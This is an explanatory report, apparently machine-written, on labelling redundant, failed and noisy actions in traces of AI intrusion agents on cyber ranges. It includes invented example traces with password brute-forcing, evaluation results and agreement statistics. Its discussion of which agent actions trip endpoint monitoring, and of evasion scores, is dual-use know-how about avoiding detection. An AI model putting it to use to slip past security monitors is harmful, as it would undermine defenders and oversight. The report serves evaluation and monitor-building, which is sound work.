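# Scoring redundant and noisy actions in the traces of language-model intrusion agents

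## What an intrusion trace records and why wasted actions are scored

An intrusion agent is a language model given the task of breaking into a network by running commands on a computer. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program runs any command in that text and returns the output to the model, which then produces the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal, gives up or reaches a set limit. Companies and government institutes run such agents against practice networks to find out what a new model could do for attackers and defenders.

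In *StealthBench*, a test of how discreetly agents do security work, Dawson and Wood (2026) gave each agent just two tools, one for writing down its thoughts and one for running a command. They write a run as an alternating list, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ, where each a is a tool call and each o is its output. The trace is that list together with the agent's instructions and any reasoning it wrote down. One tool call is one action, which is the usual unit of counting. Dawson and Wood built their test from eleven real traces, which contain 399 tool calls, or about 36 each.

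Here is a much shorter, invented trace, with the commands in plain words. The agent has to read a report on a practice network.

| Step | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the machines on the network | Two answer: a file server and a web server |
| 2 | Open the report on the file server as a guest | Access denied |
| 3 | Open the report on the file server as a guest | Access denied |
| 4 | Open the report on the file server as a guest | Access denied |
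| 5 | List the machines on the network | The same two answer |
| 6 | Read the help page on the web server | The page links to a public copy of the report |
| 7 | Open the public copy | The text of the report |

The agent succeeded, so a grader who looks only at the last line will give it full marks. Steps 3 and 4 are failed retries, which try again without fixing the cause of the failure, and together they form a small error loop. Step 5 is redundant because it gives the agent no new information and doesn't prepare for a later step. It is arguably also noisy (it leaves more observable activity than its purpose requires), because it contacts every machine again. Step 2 also failed, but it wasn't wasted, because the agent couldn't have known that the server refused guests without trying.

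The practice network is usually a cyber range, a set of machines that imitates an organisation's network and that nobody depends on. One example is The Last Ones, a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Capture-the-flag challenges are smaller, self-contained puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string.

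Most ranges are static. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) defines a static range as one whose state changes only in response to the participant's own actions. For example, no administrator notices the tenth failed login and locks the account. An agent that blunders in a static range therefore loses only time and tokens, the chunks of text by which model providers bill.

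### Why a success rate is no longer enough

The standard result of these tests is a success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reached its goal. This rate is informative as long as models often fail, but they now fail much less. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a rise in solve rates on capture-the-flag benchmarks from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to challenges that people had attempted with the help of 2025 chatbots. Those people had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total.

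Ranges held out a little longer. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model then finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6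 Astra's twelfth run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Effort also varies a lot between runs of the same model. Constantin reports one GPT-6.2 Astra run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of that model's median time and cost.

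Someone has to go through the actions to determine how much of these gaps is waste, because hours and dollars don't show it. A slower run may contain more failed retries, but it may also contain longer reasoning between commands or sensible attempts that led nowhere.

The Zero Energy result also leaves open whether the agents would have been caught. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range ran automated endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious behaviour, but it had no security team and no incident response by humans or AI. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than the institute intended. AISI had acknowledged a similar limitation in its earlier ranges, which did not penalise models for actions that would trigger security alerts. It added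 that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend that evaluators go beyond capture-the-flag challenges and passive, vulnerable systems, and include environments with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

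Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have tried a version of this with language-model agents as defenders. The attacking agent's success fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. On two practice networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, its share of captured flags fell from 100% to zero under the best defensive strategy. Several of these researchers work for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in such defenders and ranges. A bigger problem here is that the defenders hardened machines as well as watching them. Hardening can stop an attacker that has made no noise, so the drop in success doesn't show how much a noisy action reduces an attacker's chances.

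### What evaluators use the labels for

While defended ranges remain rare, labels on a trace give a rough idea of how visible an intrusion would have been. Dawson and Wood include "noise discipline" among their measures of stealth, which an agent violates by making redundant requests, retesting something already confirmed, or scanning broadly where a narrow scan would do. They point out that defensive monitoring should detect the same lapses, so a labelled trace is also useful to people building monitors.

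An agent's success rate is a poor measure of how well it avoids detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack simulation, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion the two models scored 52% and 51%, so the newer one was hardly any better at going unnoticed.

Labels also help with diagnosis. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT parts of the range, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial control systems. An error loop marked in the trace shows where a model got stuck. It can also help to separate weak skill from faults in the test set-up. In the RAND tests, a person occasionally had to work around hung processes, and a retry against a hung process reflects the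 set-up more than the model.

Short traces need the same scrutiny. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the same target. Counting only actions would have made it look more efficient than the other model.

Wasted actions also use up tokens. Evaluators usually give an agent a fixed token budget, so waste can cause failure, because tokens used on a fourth identical login are not available for the step that would have worked. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of shorter tasks, which it uses to estimate the longest task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete reliably. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate the estimate. On the ranges, where the budget goes up to 100 million tokens, AISI expects that recent models would still improve with more. A success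 rate under a cap therefore partly measures efficiency as well as skill, and counting wasted actions is one way to start separating the two.

### Wasted actions and detected actions

Wasted actions may sometimes be the ones that get an intruder caught. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise that the institute ran on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff ran several models against a staging copy of its research platform, which was separate from the live platform but had the same detection systems. In one part of the exercise, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

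A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced monitoring system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a lightweight sensor on the machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on another identity's permissions).

So only one of the two systems detected the agent from its repetition. Changing the monitoring product can change whether a defender notices an action, but not whether the action was redundant, which depends on what the agent already knew when it took it. AISI does not report whether the repeated attempts were redundant. They may not have been, since ten attempts on ten different identities could each teach the agent something new and still look alarming on a security dashboard.

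Evaluators who care about both redundancy and noise have to label them separately, because an action can have either property without the other. An agent that rereads a file saved on its own machine wastes an action that nobody at the target can see. A single action that repeats nothing can be enough to expose an intruder. Dawson and Wood describe an agent that found a valid API key (a password for programs) and pasted it into the body of a file upload, which put the key into the target's server logs. The key's owner replaced it within hours. A scorer counting only redundant actions would not have flagged that upload.

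### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Two careful readers sometimes label the same trace differently, and several statistics measure how much they disagree. In an invented example, a human expert and a model judge (a language model that grades a trace against written criteria) both review 100 actions and mark the redundant ones.

| | Expert: redundant | Expert: not redundant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
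| Judge: redundant | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge: not redundant | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision asks how many of the judge's marks were right, taking the expert's labels as the truth:

precision = correct marks / all the judge's marks = 15 / 25 = 0.60

Recall asks how many of the truly redundant actions the judge found:

recall = correct marks / all the expert's marks = 15 / 20 = 0.75

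The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two values:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

The choice of average affects how good a judge looks. If 20 of 100 actions are redundant and a judge marks all 100 as redundant, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.20. The ordinary average of the two is 0.60, which looks respectable, but F1 is 0.33.

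Kappa treats neither reader as the authority. In the table the two agree on 85 actions out of 100, which sounds impressive until one notices that both call most actions fine, so that they would agree often even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, takes this luck out:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.85, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* describes how to calculate Pₑ by multiplying the two annotators' shares for each label and adding the products, which here gives 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57. Under the interpretation in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, the pair achieved 57% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

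Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more annotators, as *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI models, notes. The formula is the same, but Pₒ is now the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all the actions, and Pₑ is the sum of the squared overall shares of each label. With three annotators and a yes-or-no label, a unanimous action scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. If three annotators are unanimous on 80 actions, split on 20, and answer "redundant" a quarter of the time overall, Pₒ is 0.87, Pₑ is 0.625 and kappa is 0.64.

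Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when a label is rare. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, because judges can all make the same mistake, such as labeling a necessary second scan redundant.

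## Rules for labelling an action redundant, failed or noisy

Annotators need a written rule for deciding when an agent already had enough information to make an action unnecessary. One of the more careful rules comes from research on agent memory rather than security.

### The three-part test

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, present a new kind of memory for language-model agents. An agent that forgets things tends to search the same places again and retry actions that have just failed, so they needed a way to count such actions. They call an action redundant if it meets all three of these conditions:

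1. It reveals no new information.
2. It causes no change that matters to the task.
3. It satisfies no precondition for a later step.

The test was designed for simulations, and most of its examples fit ALFWorld, a text-based household in which an agent has to find objects and clean, heat or move them. The third condition exempts preparatory steps. In one ALFWorld run, the agent walks back to a dresser it has already inspected because the lamp it needs is there.

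Ding and colleagues sort redundant actions into five categories that don't overlap:

| Category | What the agent does | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-observation | Gathers facts it has already observed | Searching an eliminated cupboard again while the object is still missing |
| Unnecessary search | Keeps exploring after it knows where the target is | Searching other cupboards after finding the object |
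| Unnecessary manipulation | Changes something in a way that is irrelevant or harmful to the task | Taking an object out of its correct place |
| Failed retry | Tries again without addressing the cause of the failure | Trying a locked door again without the key |
| Repeated operation | Re-applies an effect that still holds | Opening an open door |

Some actions could fit two categories, and the scheme has a rule for each such pair. When the agent looks for something it doesn't need to look for, the action is an unnecessary search if the agent already knew where the target was, and a re-observation if it didn't. When the agent tries an action again, the second attempt is a repeated operation if the agent had already achieved the effect, and a failed retry if it hadn't. An action that undoes progress is an unnecessary manipulation, while one that repeats it, such as reheating hot food, is a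 repeated operation.

An action can repeat the text of an earlier one without being redundant. An agent collecting several objects will issue several "pick up" commands in a row, and an agent that has just changed something may have good reason to look again. A retry is also legitimate once the agent has fixed the cause of the failure.

Annotators may judge an action only by what the agent could have known before taking it. Looking for an object in an unopened drawer isn't redundant just because the object later turns up somewhere else. This rule is slightly at odds with the first condition, since nobody knows what an action will reveal until it has run. To be consistent, the first condition has to mean that the agent had no reason to expect anything new. A pointless repeat is therefore still redundant even if it reveals something by luck.

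Ding and colleagues used the categories to compare LAMB with PABU, an earlier system that keeps a written summary of the agent's progress. In ALFWorld, 20.06% of PABU's actions were failed retries, while LAMB had none. They suggest that a written summary usually records that the agent tried something but often omits whether or why it failed. They would not have been led to that explanation by a total redundancy rate alone.

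The total can also mislead. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, PABU had a lower redundancy rate than LAMB (4.66% against 9.45%) but completed fewer tasks (61.5% against 83.5%). Ding and colleagues say that PABU stopped early on complex tasks, where redundant actions usually accumulate. They don't say who applied the labels or how often two annotators agreed, so their results show that the categories are useful but not that they are reliable.

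### Narrower and broader definitions

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition in some of the same simulations. A model, Kimi-K2, marked an action as "repetitive" only if it was identical or equivalent to an earlier one, came after negative feedback, produced no new information or change, and contributed nothing to the task.

In the worked example, an agent learns that a cabinet is empty and then opens it twice more, and both repeats count. Later it opens the cabinet with a key, which doesn't count because the key is new.

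The requirement for negative feedback excludes many actions. An agent that successfully lists the machines on a network twice has wasted an action under Ding and colleagues' test, but not under a strict reading of Xu and colleagues' conditions, because it received no sign that the first listing had failed. Xu and colleagues' instructions are not entirely consistent on this, since one of their examples is checking an inventory several times when it contains nothing new.

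*CARE-PO* (2026), a work on making agents' tool calls more efficient, instead has a model judge mark a call as redundant if it could be deleted or merged into a neighbouring call. Two commands that each check a different machine are therefore redundant if one command could have checked both, even though each produced something new. Under this definition, the judge found 61.0% of a base model's calls removable. This is a sensible way to measure efficiency, but a high figure doesn't mean that the agent forgot anything or got stuck.

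*CARE-PO* also reports that 116 of the 183 runs with any redundancy contained repeated calls. A search for repeats alone would miss the other 67, which contained only other kinds of redundancy.

Labelling rules also disagree about the use of hindsight. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model sort the actions in successful runs into critical, exploratory and noisy. By "noisy" they mean wasted, whether or not anyone could observe the action. The model reads the whole run, including what happened after the action, and labels the action noisy if removing it would lose neither the successful path nor anything useful learned from a side branch. In their terminal runs, 25.1% of actions were noisy in this sense.

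Hindsight makes labelling easier, because the annotator can read an action's output and see how it was later used, but the annotator may also fault actions that looked reasonable at the time. Sun and colleagues tested how well models could predict these labels before the action ran. The best general-purpose model reached an F1 of 59.9%, averaged over the three labels, and a model trained for the job reached 70.5%. Some of the errors must be the models' own, but others probably involve actions of this kind.

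For intrusion traces, Ding and colleagues' rule is the better default because most of an intruder's attempts fail, and an evaluator testing for carelessness shouldn't penalise an agent for bad luck. Labelling actions in hindsight is better for finding the shortest path that would have worked.

### Carrying the test over to intrusion traces

The rules proposed below adapt the household test to networks by analogy. This report does not include measurements of how consistently annotators would apply them.

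A command is redundant if the agent has already run an equivalent one from the same machine, against the same target and with the same access, and nothing relevant has changed since. It is a re-observation if the earlier command successfully read something, a repeated operation if the earlier command successfully changed something, and a failed retry if the earlier command failed.

Under Sun and colleagues' instructions, a repeated check is not redundant if the thing it examines has changed, because the earlier evidence is out of date. Repeating a test that fails intermittently can also provide new evidence. When two actions are duplicates, only the later one is labelled redundant, since the earlier one was informative when the agent ran it.

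A scan checks which machines or services are reachable. It is redundant if the agent already has that information. A later scan is not redundant if it looks for a detail that the earlier one left out, or if the agent runs it from a newly reached machine, because a firewall may expose different parts of the network to different machines.

The category of unnecessary search, which comes from household tasks, needs a change here. In ALFWorld, an agent that has found an object can normally pick it up. On a network, an agent may know which server holds a file but have no way to open it, in which case looking for another copy is sensible. A search should count as unnecessary only if the agent knows where the target is and has a way to access it that works or that it hasn't tried.

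Guessing a new password isn't redundant even when the guess fails, because the agent learns that the password is wrong. A guess is redundant if the server has already refused the same password for the same account and nothing has happened since that could change the result, such as a password reset.

Lockouts are an exception. Once a server reports that an account is locked, it may reject even the correct password, so a rejection no longer rules out the password tried. Further guesses are failed retries, even with new passwords, because the agent hasn't addressed the lockout.

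**Error loops.** A loop begins with the first failed retry, which is the second failure at the earliest. It ends when an attempt succeeds, when the agent changes something that could plausibly fix the cause, or when the agent moves to another sub-goal. Sun and colleagues tell annotators to count a new hypothesis, new arguments, a new environment or a new method as a real change.

The word "plausibly" leaves a lot to judgement. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried to build software by alternating between build commands, downloads, proxy settings and longer timeouts. Many of these attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download. If the agent had reason to suspect the proxy, changing the proxy settings was a proper attempt at a fix, even though it didn't work. An annotator could reasonably label very few of the failures in that trace as failed retries.

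### A separate test for noise

Dawson and Wood's "noise discipline" combines redundancy and noise, so anyone who labels the two separately needs another test. An action is noisy if the agent knew of a quieter action that would have served the same purpose. Annotators should have to name the quieter action to apply the label, because two people can't consistently apply a rule like "this looks like a lot of traffic".

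The table gives an example of each combination:

| | Not noisy | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Not redundant | Reading a server's help page for the first time | Trying 2,000 untried passwords when a clue points to a short list |
| Redundant | Printing saved scan results a second time | Repeating a scan of the whole network when nothing has changed |

A redundant action that reaches another machine is always noisy under this test, since doing nothing would have been quieter and just as useful.

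The password-guessing command in the top right cell is noisy because it sends 2,000 login attempts to one account, when a few dozen would probably have been enough.

### A procedure that a program can follow

A program can apply much of the repeated-command rule without a model judge:

1. Normalise the command text. Put options in a standard order and remove differences that don't affect what the command does, such as spacing or the format of the output.
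2. Attach the state: the machine the command ran from, its target, the account or privilege it used, and the result of any earlier equivalent command.
3. Compare each command with all earlier ones. Two commands match if their normalised text, source, target and privilege are the same and no action in between changed anything relevant.
4. Label each match from the earlier result, as a re-observation, a repeated operation or a failed retry.

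The third step is the difficult one, because a program often can't determine which changes are relevant. One cautious option is to have a human or a model judge review every match that follows a change. *Terminal Agents* warns its model judge that a repeat may be a check, or a retry after the state has changed.

The procedure gives three simple measures:

duplicate rate = actions that match an earlier action / all actions

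failed-command rate = commands that failed / all commands

longest failure streak = the largest number of failed commands in a row

The names are not standard. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses "duplicate action rate" for repeated side effects of something that should happen only once, such as sending a message. Rereading a file ten times does not affect that rate.

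The failed-command rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues could easily detect failures with a text search because ALFWorld returns the same phrase, "Nothing happens", for every invalid action, but a real command line has no such phrase.

*Terminal Agents* reports two error rates for the same agent on four benchmarks. The first is the share of all commands that fail with an error message matching a list of patterns, such as a missing command or a denied permission. It rounds to 0.0% on every benchmark. The second is the share of software installation and environment management commands that end with a non-zero exit code, which normally signals an error. It ranges from 6.8% to 13.7%. The gap isn't purely due to detection, because the two rates have different denominators, but a reader who saw only the 0.0% would think the agent hardly ever ran into errors.

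*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, defines errors more broadly, to include Python error reports, non-zero exit codes and replies marked as unsuccessful. It finds an error rate of 11.0% for terminal commands.

Exit codes don't reliably show whether an action in an intrusion trace failed. A web server often answers a rejected login with an ordinary web page, so the program that fetched the page reports success. Some search tools return a non-zero exit code when they find no match, even though the search ran correctly. A scorer therefore has to decide whether "failed" means that the command broke or that the action didn't achieve its goal, and only the second meaning is useful for password guessing.

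The length of a failure streak is also weak evidence of its cause. *Terminal Agents* describes a run in which one bad action, damaging a library that the agent's own shell needed, made command after command fail with the same message. Another agent could produce an equally long streak by trying a series of sensible ideas that didn't work.

### A worked trace of 20 actions

In this invented trace, an agent starts on machine A of a practice network and has to read a report. The last column shows whether each command has exactly the same text as an earlier one.

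| Step | Run from | Command | Result | Redundant? | Same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | List the machines on the network | B and C answer | No | |
| 2 | A | List the services on B | A web page and a login service | No | |
| 3 | A | List the services on B | The same two | Re-observation | Yes |
| 4 | A | Read B's web page | It names an account, "clerk", and hints that the password is a colour | No | |
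| 5 | A | Log in to B as clerk with "blue" | Refused | No | |
| 6 | A | Log in to B as clerk with "blue" | Refused | Failed retry | Yes |
| 7 | A | Log in to B as clerk with "blue" | Refused | Failed retry | Yes |
| 8 | A | The same login, with its options in another order | Refused | Failed retry | |
| 9 | A | Try 2,000 other passwords for clerk on B | The last one, "teal", works | No | |
| 10 | A | Log in to B as clerk with "teal" | Logged in | No | |
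| 11 | B | List the machines on the network | C and a new machine, D | No | Yes |
| 12 | B | List the machines on the network, as a table | C and D | Re-observation | |
| 13 | B | Open the shared folder on D | Refused | No | |
| 14 | B | Open the shared folder on D | Refused | Failed retry | Yes |
| 15 | B | Read the clerk's notes | The report is on D, and the notes contain a key for D | No | |
| 16 | B | Search C for the report | Nothing found | Unnecessary search | |
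| 17 | B | Load the key | Key loaded | No | |
| 18 | B | Load the key | Already loaded | Repeated operation | Yes |
| 19 | B | Read the clerk's notes | The same notes | Re-observation | Yes |
| 20 | B | Open the report on D | The text of the report | No | |

Nine of the 20 actions are redundant: three re-observations, one unnecessary search, four failed retries and one repeated operation. Step 11 isn't redundant, even though it repeats the text of step 1, because the agent has since reached B and can see a machine from there that it couldn't see from A. Step 9 tries only new passwords, so it isn't redundant either, but it is noisy because the agent had read the hint and could have started with a list of colours.

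Steps 6 to 8 are an error loop of three failed retries, and step 14 is an isolated failed retry. Under a strict reading of Xu and colleagues' definition, these four steps would be the only repetitive actions in the trace.

Exact text matching flags seven actions. Six are redundant, and the other, step 11, is a false alarm. Its precision is 6/7 (0.86) and its recall is 6/9 (0.67). The matcher misses steps 8 and 12, where the agent worded the command differently, and step 16, which doesn't repeat anything.

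The fuller procedure flags eight actions, all correctly, which raises precision to 1.00 and recall to 0.89. It finds steps 8 and 12 by normalising the text, and it no longer flags step 11 because it attaches the source machine. It still misses step 16, because recognising that step requires the information in the clerk's notes, so a person or a model judge has to label it. A real trace would be less tidy than this one.

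The duplicate rate is 0.35 with exact matching and 0.40 with the fuller procedure, compared with a true redundant share of 0.45. If a refusal counts as a failure, six commands failed (steps 5 to 8, 13 and 14), so the failed-command rate is 0.30 and the longest failure streak is four. The failures at steps 5 and 13 were reasonable first attempts.

### How the unit changes every count

All of these figures count each tool call as one action, and they change greatly if each login attempt counts as one instead. Half of the six tool calls in steps 5 to 10 are redundant. The six calls together send 2,005 login attempts to B, and only three of those attempts (0.15%) are redundant. The longest failure streak rises from four commands to 2,003 attempts.

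Tool calls suit a measure of redundancy because they are closer to the agent's decisions, while network requests suit a measure of noise because they are closer to what a defender can see. A scorer who records both can report step 9 as one reasonable decision that made a lot of noise.

The tool call is also an unstable unit, because an agent with a shell can put several commands into one call. If the agent in the example had sent steps 5 to 8 as a single call, the trace would have 17 actions. Sun and colleagues tell annotators to treat a compound call as one action and label it by its main contribution. The first login attempt was informative, so the whole call would count as useful. The redundant share would fall from 45% to 35% and the longest failure streak from four to two, although B would have received the same logins.

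Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found a much larger effect in real runs. They gave the same office tasks, set in a simulated software company, to agents with different tools. Exact repeats of an earlier call in the same task made up 16.2% of calls when agents had only a catalogue of separate functions, and 0.3% when they had only a shell. The median shell call contained four commands, and 27.5% of shell calls contained markers of loops or similar control structures. Mak and colleagues suggest that the shell may have hidden the repeats inside larger calls. The shell agents also scored much higher, so some of the drop may be a real reduction in waste, but the duplicate rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

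Their data also suggest that exact matching is a poor way to find failed retries in a shell. About 7.9% of the shell calls failed, and after 76.3% of those failures the next call began with the same command. That makes roughly six such follow-ups per 100 calls, but there were only 0.3 exact repeats per 100, so nearly all of the follow-ups must have changed something in the text. Some changes will have been real fixes and others cosmetic, like step 8, and someone has to read them to tell which.

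Splitting compound calls into individual commands would make the counts more comparable, but it would be unclear how to count loops. A loop that runs one command 2,000 times could count as one command, because the agent wrote it once, or as 2,000, because the machine ran it that often.

Labels can also apply to units smaller than an action. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) uses a model judge to mark removable passages in everything the agent writes, including its reasoning. One category is passages that restate what is already in the context. This method finds waste that an action count can't, such as an agent explaining the same plan at length before every command. However, it measures cost, and a defender sees none of this waste.

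The program around the model also affects the action count. *Terminal Agents* compares three such programs on the same 80 software tasks with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average was about 56 actions per task with OpenHands, 60 with mini-SWE-agent and 96 with SWE-agent. According to the survey, each program defines actions differently, so these totals are not in a common unit. SWE-agent also solved the most tasks, which makes it even harder to treat its 96 actions as waste. An evaluator has to convert both traces to the same unit before comparing two agents or dividing an agent's count by a human's.

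## What researchers found by reading and counting recorded runs

*PentestGPT* (2024) contains an early list of language models' wasted steps, from before most models could run commands themselves. Deng, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The models were chatbots, so a certified human tester carried out whatever they proposed and reported the results without adding advice.

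### Comparing trials with a walkthrough

The targets were 13 practice machines from two training platforms, HackTheBox and VulnHub. Such machines come with a walkthrough, a written list of the steps to full control. Deng and colleagues split the walkthroughs into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning for open services or exploiting a particular flaw. Three certified testers also attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs, and the researchers adjusted the list of sub-tasks because some machines have more than one valid solution.

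They then split each recorded trial into sub-tasks in the same way. Any sub-task that fell outside the walkthrough counted as unnecessary. These were the most common:

| Unnecessary operation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords by brute force | 75 | 92 | 68 | 235 |
| Trying publicly known vulnerabilities | 29 | 24 | 28 | 81 |
| SQL injection (slipping commands to a database) | 14 | 21 | 16 | 51 |
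| Command injection (slipping commands to the server) | 18 | 7 | 12 | 37 |

Password guessing makes up 235 of these 404 operations, or 58%. The models typically recommended it for any service that asked for a password.

GPT-4 proposed the most unnecessary operations in the table (144, against 136 for GPT-3.5 and 124 for Bard), but it also completed the most sub-tasks (95, against 42 for GPT-3.5 and 50 for Bard). A model that gets further has more chances to propose unnecessary operations. Per completed sub-task, GPT-4 proposed the fewest, about 1.5, compared with 2.5 for Bard and 3.2 for GPT-3.5. This is only a rough correction for progress, because the two counts may not cover the same number of trials.

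A bigger problem is that people write walkthroughs after they have found the solution. Some of the harder machines contain services that look vulnerable but aren't. A walkthrough leaves these out, although anyone working without the solution would probably waste time on a few. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that professional testers often try the same techniques first. If actions were judged by what the agent knew at the time, many of the 404 operations would be reasonable first attempts. The table measures departures from a known solution, which include more than redundant actions.

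The same study sorted the reasons for failure across 195 trials:

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Generated a false command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not build a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

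The totals add up to 285, so some trials must have more than one cause. A model that has lost its context no longer has the results of its earlier tests, so it is likely to repeat them, but the table doesn't count these repeats. "Deadlock" is the category closest to an error loop, though it may also cover models that could not produce a new approach. The count of false commands may be too low, because the testers sometimes corrected a command that would have worked in an older version of a tool.

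### Explaining why agents loop

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) looked at loops more directly by running six systems on 14 practice machines. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked as plain chat agents, while PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal divided the work among several modules that all ran on GPT-4. The researchers counted an agent as stuck in a loop if it kept running the same command or process without adapting its strategy.

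Huang and colleagues attribute looping and repetition to three causes:

- In 68% of cases, the prompts that drive the agent contained no explicit stop condition.
- In 22%, the agent's modules did not share a record of what they had done.
- In 10%, the model tended to repeat steps that seemed safe.

These figures are unusually specific, but Huang and colleagues don't say how many loops they examined, who assigned the causes or what rule they followed. The causes are also hard to tell apart in a trace, because an agent that lacks a stop condition and an agent that favours safe steps both leave the same command twice. Researchers would have to add a stop condition, run the agent again and count the remaining loops to separate the two causes.

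The study included experiments of roughly this kind, but they measured the share of sub-tasks each agent completed, not how many loops disappeared. The researchers added modules to the agents one at a time. Adaptive planning, which they present as the remedy for missing stop conditions, raised AutoAttacker's completion rate from 25.9% to 53.0%. Messages between modules raised it to 41.5%, and a shared memory raised it to 38.2%. That order fits the claim that stop conditions matter most, but with PentestGPT, messages helped more than planning (57.4% against 52.2%).

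Another table in the same study makes the percentages even harder to interpret, because it gives a "stuck in loop" rate of 50% for AutoAttacker and 0% for the other five systems. If the zeros are right, the breakdown of causes covers only AutoAttacker's loops, and Huang and colleagues had rebuilt AutoAttacker from its published description. The loops could come from the original design or from the rebuild. They probably don't come from GPT-4 alone, since PentestGPT also ran on GPT-4 and had none. The looping category also includes runs that ended too early, which a missing stop condition would not easily explain.

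One reason for failure listed in this study is that the agent at first ignored the correct password-guessing strategy, with rates between 40% and 70% depending on the system. In the earlier study, by contrast, password guessing was the most common form of waste. At least one machine, Falafel, appears in both studies. Whether a guess counts as wasted or overdue depends on the solution the scorer uses.

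### Two coders and 200 failed runs

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their method much more clearly. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study. Two researchers independently read 200 traces of failed attempts, 40 from each of five agent systems. They used open coding, which means they developed the categories from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list. They settled disagreements by discussion, so the published labels don't show how often the two first disagreed.

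| Failure | Share of the 200 traces |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning failures** | **58%** |
| Context forgetting | 18% |
| Premature commitment to one path | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and exploiting | 12% |
| Failure to link the stages of an attack | 12% |

A trace shows a capability gap if the agent describes the right approach but gets the command wrong. If the agent had already used its tools successfully and still lost track of the task, the trace shows a planning failure, which Deng and colleagues call a complexity barrier.

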